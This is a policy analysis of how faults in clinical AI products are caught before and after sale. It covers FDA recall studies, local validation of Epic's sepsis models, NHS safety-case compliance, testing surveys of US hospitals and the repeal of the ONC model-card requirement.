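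Of the 182 recalls, 43.4% came within 12 months of clearance, but 96.6% of devices had no recall in their first year. 93.5% had none within three years, and 91.8% had none within five. The recalled devices averaged three recalls each, so a few devices with several early recalls account for a large share of the total.

Lee and colleagues report that early recalls make up about twice as large a share of recalls for AI devices as for all 510(k) devices. This may be partly because many AI devices are new. The FDA authorised 253 of them in 2024 alone, and any recall of a device that has been on sale for only ten months is an early one.

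The same study found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for type of manufacturer, period of clearance and medical specialty. Because recalls are rare, the risk was also roughly 2.8 times as high. Publicly traded manufacturers had 5.9 times the odds of recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch early. Another possible explanation is that larger companies sell more copies, so more users can notice a fault.

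Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, reached a less certain result. They studied Windecker's 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled, and estimated how various features affected the time until recall. They used the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of recall in two groups at any given time after authorisation. Devices whose summaries did not say whether there had been a clinical study had a hazard ratio of 1.39 compared with devices that had been clinically studied. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability according to the model, was 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with a recall rate more than three times as high, but also with no difference.

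### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the gap between 182 recalls and 43 comes from how the two studies counted. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event, so a device with five recalls added five to the total. Ren and colleagues counted each recalled device once. Counted by device, the figures are 60 out of 950 for Lee and colleagues and 43 out of 903 for Ren and colleagues.

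The remaining difference of 17 devices is harder to explain. Ren's data stop at the end of August 2024, while Lee's team searched the recall database in the second half of November, using a longer list. The later search date probably accounts for less than half of the difference. If 3.4% of devices have a first recall during their first year and fewer do in later years, three months would add at most about eight recalled devices. The two teams may also have matched recalls to devices differently, but neither paper reconciles the counts.

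Ren's unadjusted data give an estimate of the effect of clinical evidence similar to Lee's. In Ren's data, companies recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those whose summaries lacked this information. Combining the last two groups and comparing them with the first gives an odds ratio of about 3.1, close to Lee's 2.8. The association is much weaker in Ren's model, which adjusts for more than 30 other features.

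One of these features is hardware. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. A scanner with built-in AI can overheat or break, which a clinical study of its algorithm would not predict. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a product included hardware. If makers of physical devices report fewer clinical studies, part of their result may reflect hardware faults rather than differences in testing.

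However, Ren's model may adjust for too much, because it includes problems that users and manufacturers reported after sale. If poor testing leads to more problems, and those problems lead to recalls, adjusting for the problems hides some of the effect of poor testing. The statistical method also pulls uncertain estimates towards no effect, which is sensible with only 43 recalled devices but makes a moderate effect hard to detect. The true association may well lie between the two estimates.

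The strongest predictor in *PROACTIVE-AI*, a tool for predicting recalls, was the number of patients in clinical trials. This is not independent evidence, because the tool's developers built it on the dataset that Lee and colleagues had compiled.

### What recalls can show about checks before sale

In Ren's data, companies recalled 30 of the 398 devices that had no reported clinical study. If clinical studies themselves prevent recalls, studying these devices might have cut that number to about 10, based on the 2.6% recall rate among devices with studies. Based on Ren's adjusted estimates, there would have been only about eight fewer recalls, and the uncertainty range includes zero.

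Neither study can show that the clinical studies caused the difference. Companies that pay for a clinical study may also write better software and keep better records. A careful company might also be quicker to recall a faulty device, which would make the benefit of its testing look smaller than it is. An experiment that required clinical studies for some devices and not others would settle the question, but nobody has done one.

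Recall data also can't show what share of faults the FDA's review catches, because the recall database leaves out faults that reviewers find before sale and faults that nobody ever finds. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls.

Most local faults would also be missing from recall data. If a hospital finds that its alert cut-off is too high, it changes the setting, and no one has a reason to recall the product. A low recall rate is therefore some evidence that faults shared across sites are rare or hard to notice, but it is very weak evidence of how products perform at individual sites.

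Ren's findings on how people used the devices come closest to describing local faults. Thirty-one devices had reports of usage problems, including failure to use the product as the manufacturer expected, and companies recalled 12 of them. The hazard ratio was 3.33, with an interval of 0.97 to 10.71, which again narrowly includes 1, the value for no effect. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems may arise when hospitals use devices in settings unlike those where they were originally tested. That would be a reason to test products in more kinds of hospital before sale.

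However, the finding is a weak guide to which devices will fail. Some of the reports came from safety notices that manufacturers publish in Europe when they take corrective action, so a notice and a recall may record the same event. The model also treats a reported problem as a fixed feature of the device, regardless of when the report arrived, so a regulator could not have used it when deciding whether to allow the sale.

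The studies support asking for clinical evidence before sale, because devices that had it were recalled less often in both datasets. The studies do not show how much harm the extra evidence would prevent, or whether it would reduce the need for local checks.

### Software outside device approval

This applies only to products that the FDA treats as devices and reviews. The agency regulates "a subset" of AI applications in healthcare, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Much of the decision support inside patient-record software can fall outside it.

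Decision-support software avoids regulation as a device only if it meets four conditions, which the FDA explains in its guidance of January 2026. The software must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and single test results. It must offer recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement. The professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently.

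Small differences can determine whether software counts as a device. Software that reads a patient's daily blood chemistry results and suggests several suitable intravenous fluids can be exempt. Software that reads hourly heart rate and oxygen measurements and warns that a patient is getting worse is a device, because it analyses a pattern and supports an urgent decision. The guidance also lists sepsis alarms as devices, so in the FDA's view the alert in the 20-bed hospital is a device, whether or not the agency has reviewed it.

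The 2026 guidance also relaxes enforcement for some software that makes a single, specific recommendation. The FDA still regards such a recommendation as too directive for the exemption, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy can cover a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar information, but not one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance does not define how developers should decide when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate", so the developer makes the first decision about whether its own product needs a review.

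The FDA recommends that exempt software come with a plain-language description of the data behind the algorithm and the validation results. This description could be very useful to a hospital, but no FDA reviewer checks it before sale. A separate federal programme certifies patient-record software, but this certification does not approve each predictive model as a device.

Developers also make the first judgement about whether the lowest-risk products need review. The FDA publishes categories of Class I and Class II devices that need no 510(k), and a developer that believes its product fits one can start selling without a review. The exemption does not apply if the product has a different intended use or a fundamentally different technology from others of its type, but enforcing this limit depends on someone noticing the difference. Only two of Windecker's 903 devices were exempt. That number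 probably understates how many are on sale, since the FDA compiles its list largely from public summaries of its reviews, which exempt products don't have.

For a thinly resourced hospital, these boundaries matter more than the details of the 510(k) route, because a product with a small classification error can reach the hospital with neither an upstream review nor a local test. The hospital could at least ask the supplier whether the FDA has authorised the product and for what intended use, or, if the FDA has not, why the supplier thinks the product is exempt.

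### Generative AI

The FDA has not yet decided how to review generative AI, which produces text or images and can give different answers to the same question. The Medical Futurist found no authorised device that used it as of September 2026, while MedTech Dive says only that most authorised AI devices do not. Hospitals already use generative tools for tasks that generally fall outside device regulation, such as drafting clinical notes.

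In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. The paper does not change policy and is not draft guidance. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could be months or years away, and the discussion paper leaves open which generative products count as devices.

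*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a proposed two-stage approval process that resembles the way doctors qualify. Developers would first run standard tests of the product's clinical knowledge, analysis and safety. They would then confirm its performance in conditions closer to practice, for example on real patient records or in a shadow deployment (similar to a silent run). The evidence required would depend on how independently the product acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

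The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to adopt it. The approach is worth considering for generative AI because a test before sale covers only a small part of what users may ask, and the product may change later.

But the exchange would rely less on a check that covers every copy and more on one that may not. If monitoring depended on clinicians reviewing samples of the output, most findings would come from hospitals with enough clinicians to do the reviews, and a fault that mainly affected small rural hospitals could go unnoticed. The FDA could reduce this risk by requiring developers to collect and review samples from every type of site, including sites that cannot do the work themselves.

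## Checks made by deployers

Most local faults appear only when a hospital connects a product to its own records and staff start to use it. The hospital can look for them by validating the product locally on its own data. It can also write a risk assessment, which costs less and needs no patient data but cannot measure how many patients the product misses.

### How local validation works

A full validation usually starts with a silent run, in which the model operates but staff do not see its alerts. This can reveal connection faults, such as laboratory results that never reach the model, without harming anyone. It also prevents alerts from influencing the results. Researchers use certain orders to identify sepsis, and a visible alert can prompt those orders, helping to produce a case that seems to confirm the alert.

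A hospital that depends on an older product may struggle to arrange a silent run. In their 2026 study of Epic's second sepsis model, Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the four health systems needed working alerts, so they switched to the new version and ran the old one in the background. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, so the new alerts probably had little effect on which patients counted as cases.

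The hospital then compares the scores with what happened to the patients. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. To calculate either, someone must first decide which patients had sepsis. Software can apply standard criteria to thousands of records, but the results do not always match what doctors conclude from the full notes. A small hospital could ask a doctor to read the notes of a few dozen patients, which takes time but little statistical skill.

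A good average can hide poor results in one group of patients, so the hospital should repeat the comparison by age, sex and ethnicity. Wong and colleagues did this at all four sites. Performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they saw no sign that the model performed disproportionately badly for any group. A hospital with few patients in a group could not reach that conclusion from its own data.

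Choosing a cut-off means trading missed cases against false alarms, and that trade-off is much worse at some hospitals than others. Going by Wong's figures, a cut-off low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases would flag about 19% of all encounters at the University of Michigan, but only 5% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Michigan could raise its cut-off to give its nurses fewer alerts, but it would then miss more patients with sepsis. A developer can't make that choice well without knowing how many false alarms a particular ward can handle.

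A workflow test checks whether anyone acts on the alert in time. When the model correctly predicted sepsis at Emory Healthcare, it did so a median of 1.4 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting it, compared with 7.1 hours at Michigan. An alert left unread for two hours would lose a lead of 1.4 hours. Wong and colleagues also estimate that staff would have to look into 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours reduces interruptions but does not make the alerts more accurate. Even a small hospital could do a useful workflow test by watching how staff handle alerts over a few shifts.

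The hospital has to repeat much of this work when the product or its surroundings change, so a budget that covers only the first validation is too small.

### Epic's first sepsis model

The best-known local validation of a hospital AI product took place at the University of Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At a cut-off of 6, the model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). About 12% of the hospitalisations with alerts involved sepsis.

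Many of the correct alerts added little, because doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 were for patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or one such patient for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

The Michigan team found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Much of the gap comes from how each defined sepsis. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated each one from the doctor's first intervention, as a co-author explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that US health agencies use, and excluded scores generated after doctors had begun to act. The co-author thought Epic's definition was imprecise and meant little to hospitals or patients, but did not think its analysis was wrong.

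The case is an imperfect argument for local validation. The model's main faults, its definition of sepsis and its use of antibiotics as a predictor, were common faults that an examiner could have found before sale, but no examiner had to look for them. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* points out that the tool did not need an FDA review and that no formal system monitored its performance across sites. Michigan could find the problem because it had researchers and tens of thousands of patients.

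Later studies supported the result. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests. Performance also varied by hospital. Among the nine networked hospitals that Patel and colleagues list, the model did worst at the two where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and best at two with rates below 5%. Hospitals with many sepsis patients, which had the most to gain from a good alert, seem to have got a particularly poor one.

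Epic disputed the 2021 findings (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*) but replaced the model. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that work on the new version began in February 2021 and customers received it in August 2022. Epic also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the new version trains on each hospital's own data.

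Work on the replacement began before the Michigan paper came out later that year, so the paper cannot have prompted it, although Epic may already have known of similar results. The replacement had a higher AUROC than the old version at all four sites in the 2026 study, where the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the old version had been on sale since 2018, so hospitals had used it for about four years before they could switch.

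### Other products and other hospitals

Sepsis is hard to define and predict, so it may make developers' figures look worse than they usually are. Patel and colleagues pooled the external validations of five Epic tools and compared them with Epic's own results.

| Epic tool | Outside studies | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 7 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
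| Sepsis, first version | 3 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 3 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure for the deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, was almost exactly right on average, but results varied between hospitals. Among surgical patients at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. Some of the other gaps in the table may be due more to unusual patients than to optimistic claims by developers. For example, one of the two studies of missed appointments covered only people with HIV.

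Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, studied differences between hospitals under more controlled conditions. They used records of 70,126 intensive-care stays at 179 US hospitals to build simple models that predict death in hospital. They trained a model at each of the ten hospitals with the most stays and tested it at the others, always with the same number of patients. The AUROC typically fell by only 0.018 when a model moved, and in some cases it rose. The median drop was 0.087 for models from the hospital with the most stays.

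The predicted risks were less reliable than the ranking of patients. Singh and colleagues measured this with the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when high risks are too high and low risks too low. The median slope at a new hospital was 0.85. A doctor there could still use such a model to decide whom to see first, but should not take a predicted 40% risk of death literally.

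They also compared a combined group of Black, Hispanic and Asian patients with everyone else. The share of deaths that a model failed to predict typically differed between the two groups by 5 to 17 percentage points, and was sometimes higher for the minority group and sometimes for the majority. A hospital could not have guessed the size of this gap from the AUROC, so there is good reason to check subgroups separately.

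When Singh and colleagues pooled hospitals by region and trained on the combined data, most of the variation in AUROC disappeared and the median calibration slope rose to 0.97. Part of the improvement may come from the larger training sets, which had 5,000 stays instead of 1,631. The median gap between the groups of patients shrank from 9 percentage points to 4. A developer that trains on many hospitals can therefore prevent some local faults that deployers would otherwise have to look for.

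### How many patients a check needs

Singh and colleagues ran their hospital-by-hospital tests at only 10 of the 179 hospitals, because the others had too few patients. The average hospital in the data had about 390 stays. At a death rate of 6%, that is about 24 deaths, too few to judge a model that predicts death.

Suppose a hospital expects its sepsis alert to have a sensitivity of 80% and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The standard formula gives the number of sepsis cases it needs:

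n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

If 2% of admissions involve sepsis, the hospital must wait for 12,300 admissions. That takes about four years at a hospital with 3,000 admissions a year, but under three months in a hospital group with 60,000. The number of cases needed depends on the question being tested.

| What the hospital wants to know | Sepsis cases needed | Time at 3,000 admissions a year | Time at 60,000 admissions a year |
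|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to within 10 points | 62 | 1 year | 3 weeks |
| Sensitivity to within 5 points | 246 | 4 years | 2.5 months |
| The same, for a group with a tenth of the cases | 2,460 | 41 years | 2 years |
| Whether sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 70% | 291 before and 291 after | 5 years each | 3 months each |

The last row is the most discouraging for a small hospital because it concerns the repeat check. It assumes that the hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. Epic replaced its first sepsis model after about four years, and a hospital that began counting on the first day would still have been collecting its "before" cases at that point.

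More funding alone does not remove this limit, because it does not increase the number of patients with sepsis. If the supplier allowed it, the hospital could run the software on records from four years of past admissions without waiting for new cases. But those records would describe the hospital as it used to be, and a recent change in the laboratory would barely affect the result.

Missed cases take a long time to measure because sepsis is rare, but a hospital can learn other things much faster. Nearly all its patients are free of sepsis, so false alarms are easy to count. One month at the smaller hospital would include about 245 patients without sepsis, enough to measure a specificity of 90% to within 4 points. A fault that affects everyone, such as laboratory results in the wrong units, might be obvious after a dozen patients. A 20-bed hospital can find gross local faults and an unmanageable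 volume of alerts by itself, but it needs data from other hospitals as well as its own to get good evidence on missed cases.

### Safety cases in the English NHS

England requires every deployer to carry out a check, which offers a rare chance to see how often deployers comply with such a law. Two standards apply to digital products that the National Health Service (NHS) uses in care. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to identify and reduce its product's clinical risks and to write a safety case, which it can reuse for all its customers. DCB0160 requires each organisation that deploys the product to write its own safety case, covering the product's introduction, use, updates and retirement. In each organisation, a clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained in digital safety, must do the assessment.

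The deployer's safety case is a risk assessment and need not include local validation. A careful officer writing one might foresee that night staff will ignore an alert, but would not learn the model's sensitivity.

Compliance with both standards is a legal duty, but no central body monitors it. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues therefore sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. These were hospital and other care trusts, ambulance trusts and integrated care boards, which plan local services. Of the 204 that replied, 178 reported 14,747 deployments between them. A product used by ten organisations counts as ten deployments.

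| Safety cases on file | Share of deployments | Number of deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and deployer's | 17.3% | 1,612 of 9,292 |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% | 746 of 8,560 |
| Deployer's only | 4.6% | 415 of 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 5,982 of 8,536 |

Some organisations answered only some of the questions, so the shares have different denominators and add up to slightly more than 100%. Deployers had their own safety case for about 22% of deployments, which is the coverage figure to use in the catch-rate formula.

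Even the manufacturer's safety case was on file for only about a quarter of deployments. A shortage of patients or statisticians can't explain this, because the deployer only has to ask for the document and keep it. One organisation replied that it kept no record and did not request the safety case when buying, because suppliers should provide it by default. So some of the missing documents probably exist, but an officer who has not seen the manufacturer's list of risks will struggle to assess what those risks mean on a particular ward.

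Deployers had written their own document about two-thirds of the time when the manufacturer's was on file, but in only about 6% of deployments when it was missing. These figures are rough because the denominators differ. The gap may simply reflect well-run organisations collecting both documents. Possibly, though, the manufacturer's document makes the local one much easier to write, in which case getting suppliers to hand it over would be a low-effort way to get more deployers to write their own.

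Organisations with many products seem to have struggled most. The average organisation had both safety cases for 34.7% of its products, twice the share across all deployments, which means that organisations with more products tended to cover a smaller share of them. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance. The fully compliant trust with the most products had 50, while the average trust reported 107.

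The data cover digital health products of all kinds and do not separate out AI products, for which compliance could be better or worse. Documents are also poor evidence of safety. Oskrochi and colleagues know of safety cases that were lightly edited templates or copies from other organisations, and they did not assess the quality of the ones they counted. Organisations also differed on what to include, and trusts reported anywhere from 3 to 1,115 products. At least two of the four authors do paid work in clinical safety, which gives them a commercial interest in stricter enforcement, although the counts came from the NHS organisations.

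Some of the gaps concern old software. A council of clinical safety officers has argued that systems with many years of trouble-free use probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that faults can go unnoticed for just as long. They cite QRISK2, a calculator that doctors use to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease and stroke. In one supplier's software, coding errors produced wrong risk scores from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. The example weakens the council's argument, but it also shows the limits of the paperwork, because a local risk assessment would probably not have exposed these errors in the supplier's software.

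*Unfit for the future?* (2026), a follow-up study by the same researchers, examined staffing. According to BMJ Group, organisations had on average about one full-time equivalent safety officer, with 1.3 at trusts and 0.4 at integrated care boards. If the average trust has 107 products, each full-time officer is responsible for about 80. At 220 working days a year, that leaves less than three days per product, including any updates.

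Even that is probably too generous, because most officers do the job alongside other duties. At 11 organisations, the job was part of a senior leader's role, such as chief nurse. The researchers also blame a poor understanding of the standards, weak oversight and ineffective procedures for checking products. Hiring more officers would therefore solve only part of the problem. It would not, for example, enable a trust to assess products it does not know it uses.

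### Local testing in US hospitals

US hospitals report far more testing. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) found that, in a 2023 survey, 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models. Of those, 61% tested accuracy on their own data and 44% tested for bias, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in a health system tested more. Hospitals that had built their own models also tested more than those that relied on their records supplier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. A hospital that buys a model knows less about how it works, so it arguably has more need to test it.

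The next year's survey showed improvement. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, counted the hospitals that had tested all or most of their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, a separate analysis of the two surveys, gives almost identical totals.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Tested accuracy, 2023 | Tested accuracy, 2024 | Tested bias, 2023 | Tested bias, 2024 |
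|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |
| Members of a health system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Critical access | 59% | 59% | 41% | 47% |

The improvement in accuracy testing did not extend to independent hospitals. Among those using predictive AI, the share that reported testing most of their models for accuracy fell by three points. That fall could be chance, because fewer than 200 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive AI, but a rise as large as the one at system hospitals would probably have shown up. Over the same year, the share of independent hospitals using predictive AI rose from 31% to 37%. Together, these figures imply that the share of all independent hospitals using predictive AI without reporting accuracy tests on most of their models rose from about 17% to 22%.

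Belonging to a health system seems to affect whether a hospital tests its models more than size does. In 2024, 65% of hospitals with up to 100 beds had tested most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. This may be partly because the survey asked about tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a small member hospital could answer yes if the system's main hospital had run the tests. The small hospital then does not have to wait a long time to collect enough cases, but tests run elsewhere could miss faults caused by its own laboratory or staffing.

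Testing was less common after a model went into use. In 2024, 58% of hospitals evaluated or monitored all or most of their models at that stage, but only 38% of independent hospitals did. For a small hospital, the repeat check also needs more cases than the first one.

The gap between these figures and England's 22% is probably smaller than it looks. The English researchers counted deployments with a document on file, while the US survey counted hospitals that said they had tested most of their models. The chief information officer usually answered for the hospital, and nobody asked to see a report. A hospital could count anything from a three-month silent run to an afternoon with a spreadsheet as testing. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. The analysts adjusted for size, ownership and similar characteristics, but if hospitals with better testing were also more likely to respond, the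 true share is lower.

Richwine and colleagues analysed the 2025 survey and reported on hospitals' use of AI, but not on whether hospitals tested it. The share of hospitals using generative AI more than doubled in a year, to 77%. Critical access hospitals were less likely than others to use predictive AI, even after adjusting for other characteristics, but showed no clear difference in their use of generative AI. The most common generative tool drafts a clinical note from a recording of the patient's visit. It produces no risk score to compare with an outcome, so a clinician has to check the note against what the patient and doctor said. Even a 20-bed hospital produces enough notes for a useful sample within weeks, but it may have no clinician with time to check them.

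## Information and contracts passed from developer to deployer

A hospital that cannot test a product may still be able to judge whether the product suits it if the developer states the intended use, the test results, the known limits and what it assumed about the buyer. The hospital can then compare these statements with its own patients, equipment and staff. A contract settles who must do what, such as who monitors the alerts and who pays if they fail. This costs far less than a silent run, but the hospital will find a fault this way only if the developer's statements are specific enough to check and someone at the hospital can act on a mismatch.

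### Listing assumptions for an unknown buyer

Makers of car parts face a similar problem, because they often design a part before they know which vehicle will contain it. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers normally start with the vehicle, identify and grade the hazards it could face on the road, and derive safety requirements for each part. A company designing a general-purpose chip has no vehicle to start with, so the standard lets it develop the chip as a "safety element out of context". The company assumes the requirements a carmaker would probably set, designs the chip to meet them and records its assumptions.

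Suppose the chip could freeze (the figures here are invented). The chipmaker might assume that a separate timer in the vehicle will detect the freeze within 50 milliseconds and put the brakes into a safe state. The carmaker has to confirm this assumption when it builds the chip into a braking system. If the timer takes 200 milliseconds, the carmaker must change the timer, have the chip changed or show that the slower response is still safe. When a carmaker and a supplier develop a part together, the standard also requires them to sign an agreement that assigns each safety task to one of them.

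A developer could write a similar list for the sepsis alert. Most of the assumptions below come from problems that Wong and colleagues measured in large hospitals.

| The developer assumes that | How a small hospital could check | What to do if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory returns a blood count soon after a patient arrives | Compare arrival and result times for 50 patients | Screen patients by hand until the result arrives |
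| Staff respond to alerts within an hour | Watch a few shifts, including a night | Change who receives the alerts |
| The hospital has chosen its own cut-off | Ask whether anyone changed the default | Count the alerts at several cut-offs and pick one |
| The hospital has 35,000 past encounters for fitting the model | Count them | Ask for a version fitted to similar hospitals |
| Laboratory results reach the model in the right units | Compare a dozen results with the laboratory's own records | Have the supplier correct the connection |

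A nurse and an IT worker could probably do all five checks in a week or two. They still would not know how many sepsis cases the model misses, but they could find several local faults that no examiner could have seen before sale.

The comparison with cars has limits. Carmakers employ safety engineers and are responsible for the whole vehicle, so they have the means and a strong reason to read a chipmaker's list of assumptions. An assumption about a timer also specifies a number that can be checked, while "patients similar to those in the training data" is hard for anyone to confirm. And a developer could protect itself by listing so many assumptions that the hospital could be blamed for almost any failure. A useful list would be short and include only assumptions the hospital can check.

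### Source attributes in US record software

The US briefly required something like this for predictive tools. ONC runs a certification programme for patient-record software. Its January 2024 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-1), required certified software to let users see how the developer had designed, trained and evaluated each predictive tool it supplied. Developers also had to manage those tools' risks and publish a summary of how they did so.

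From January 2025, the software had to provide 31 pieces of information, called source attributes, about each tool. Many people call such a summary a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule's repeal, lists attributes including the tool's developer and funder, its intended patients, its known risks, how the developer validated it and how well it performed. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists uses outside the tool's scope and whether the tool uses demographic or social data. The information had to be written in plain language and appear on the screen or one link away.

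The rule required disclosure but set no minimum level of accuracy. If nobody outside the company had validated a tool, the software only had to show that information about outside validation was unavailable. Even that could help a small hospital, which might reasonably hesitate to use a sepsis alert that nobody outside the company had tested.

The attributes also reached hospitals that could not have negotiated for them. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to join some Medicare programmes, and 96% of them had it in 2021, according to the Federal Register (2025). A 20-bed hospital therefore had a right to the same information as a university medical centre, at least for tools from its record supplier.

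It is less clear how many faults the attributes would have exposed. A careful reader would probably have noticed the poor definition of sepsis in Epic's first sepsis model from a description of its output and validation. The reader might not have learned that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, since developers apparently had to disclose the use of demographic and social data but not every predictor.

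### Why the agency withdrew the requirement

ONC proposed removing both the attributes and the risk-management duty in December 2025, less than a year after hospitals began to receive the information. One of several reasons it gave in the Federal Register was that President Trump had revoked an earlier executive order on AI safety and told agencies to review rules connected with it. ONC conceded that it had first proposed the attributes more than six months before the revoked order, but considered their aims similar.

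Developers had also told ONC that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes. The agency knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute. It also knew of no hospital that had dropped a poor algorithm, or tested one on local data, because of the attributes. When it wrote HTI-1, ONC had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone, but it now concluded that these benefits were not appearing.

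The agency's other main argument was that HTI-1 treated companies unequally. The rule covered developers of certified record software but not the many other companies selling similar AI tools to hospitals, and ONC had no power to cover them all. The covered developers complained that this put them at a disadvantage and slowed innovation.

The final rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026. Most of it takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC had wanted to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to a letter from the California Attorney General (2026). It removed 14 and revised another seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification*, calls this a significant retreat, but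 ONC still removed the source attributes.

### Who was supposed to read them

A large majority of public comments opposed removing the attributes, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that the main readers had always been the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, not clinicians at the bedside. If so, the number of clinicians who open a model card during care is a poor measure of its value, because one committee member who reads it before purchase can protect every patient in the hospital.

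The objection is partly sound, but ONC had found no evidence that administrators used the attributes either. The stronger reply is that hardly anyone had looked for such evidence. Nobody had to publish figures on who opened the attributes. The 2023 and 2024 surveys of hospitals' own testing came too early to show an effect, and Richwine and colleagues' analysis of the 2025 survey did not cover testing. After less than a year, we can conclude little either way from the lack of public evidence.

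The nearest evidence comes from NHS safety cases in England. Organisations that had the manufacturer's document were more likely to have written their own, but for most deployments the organisation did not have the manufacturer's document on file, despite the legal duty.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC also argued in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Neither replaces the attributes, because the FDA does not review exempt decision-support software and the nondiscrimination rule applies to healthcare providers, not developers. It requires providers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A hospital therefore still has this duty but loses its right to some of the information it needs to meet it.

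From 28 December, the programme will not require developers to update their existing model cards or write new ones, though they may well keep the existing cards, since deleting them saves little. Hospitals had been asking for more help. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, June 2026) reported that the healthcare sector wanted ONC's parent department to support AI governance and help evaluate tools.

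### Which contract terms help to find faults

Without a federal requirement, a hospital can rely on getting this information only if its contract requires it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write all 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and require them again with every update. That is a sensible start, but a model card describes the product in general, and a contract can also cover what happens at a particular hospital.

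Test results are most useful when the supplier gives them separately for each test site. A small hospital can then see how much performance can vary between sites and look for the site most like itself. An average from three large hospitals is a poor guide to performance at a fourth. The contract should also let the hospital run the model on its own past records.

The supplier has to give notice of model changes early enough for the hospital to act. In a 30-day notice period, a hospital with 3,000 admissions a year would see only about five sepsis cases, too few to test the new version. The supplier should therefore share its own results for the new version and keep the old one running until the hospital has reset its cut-off.

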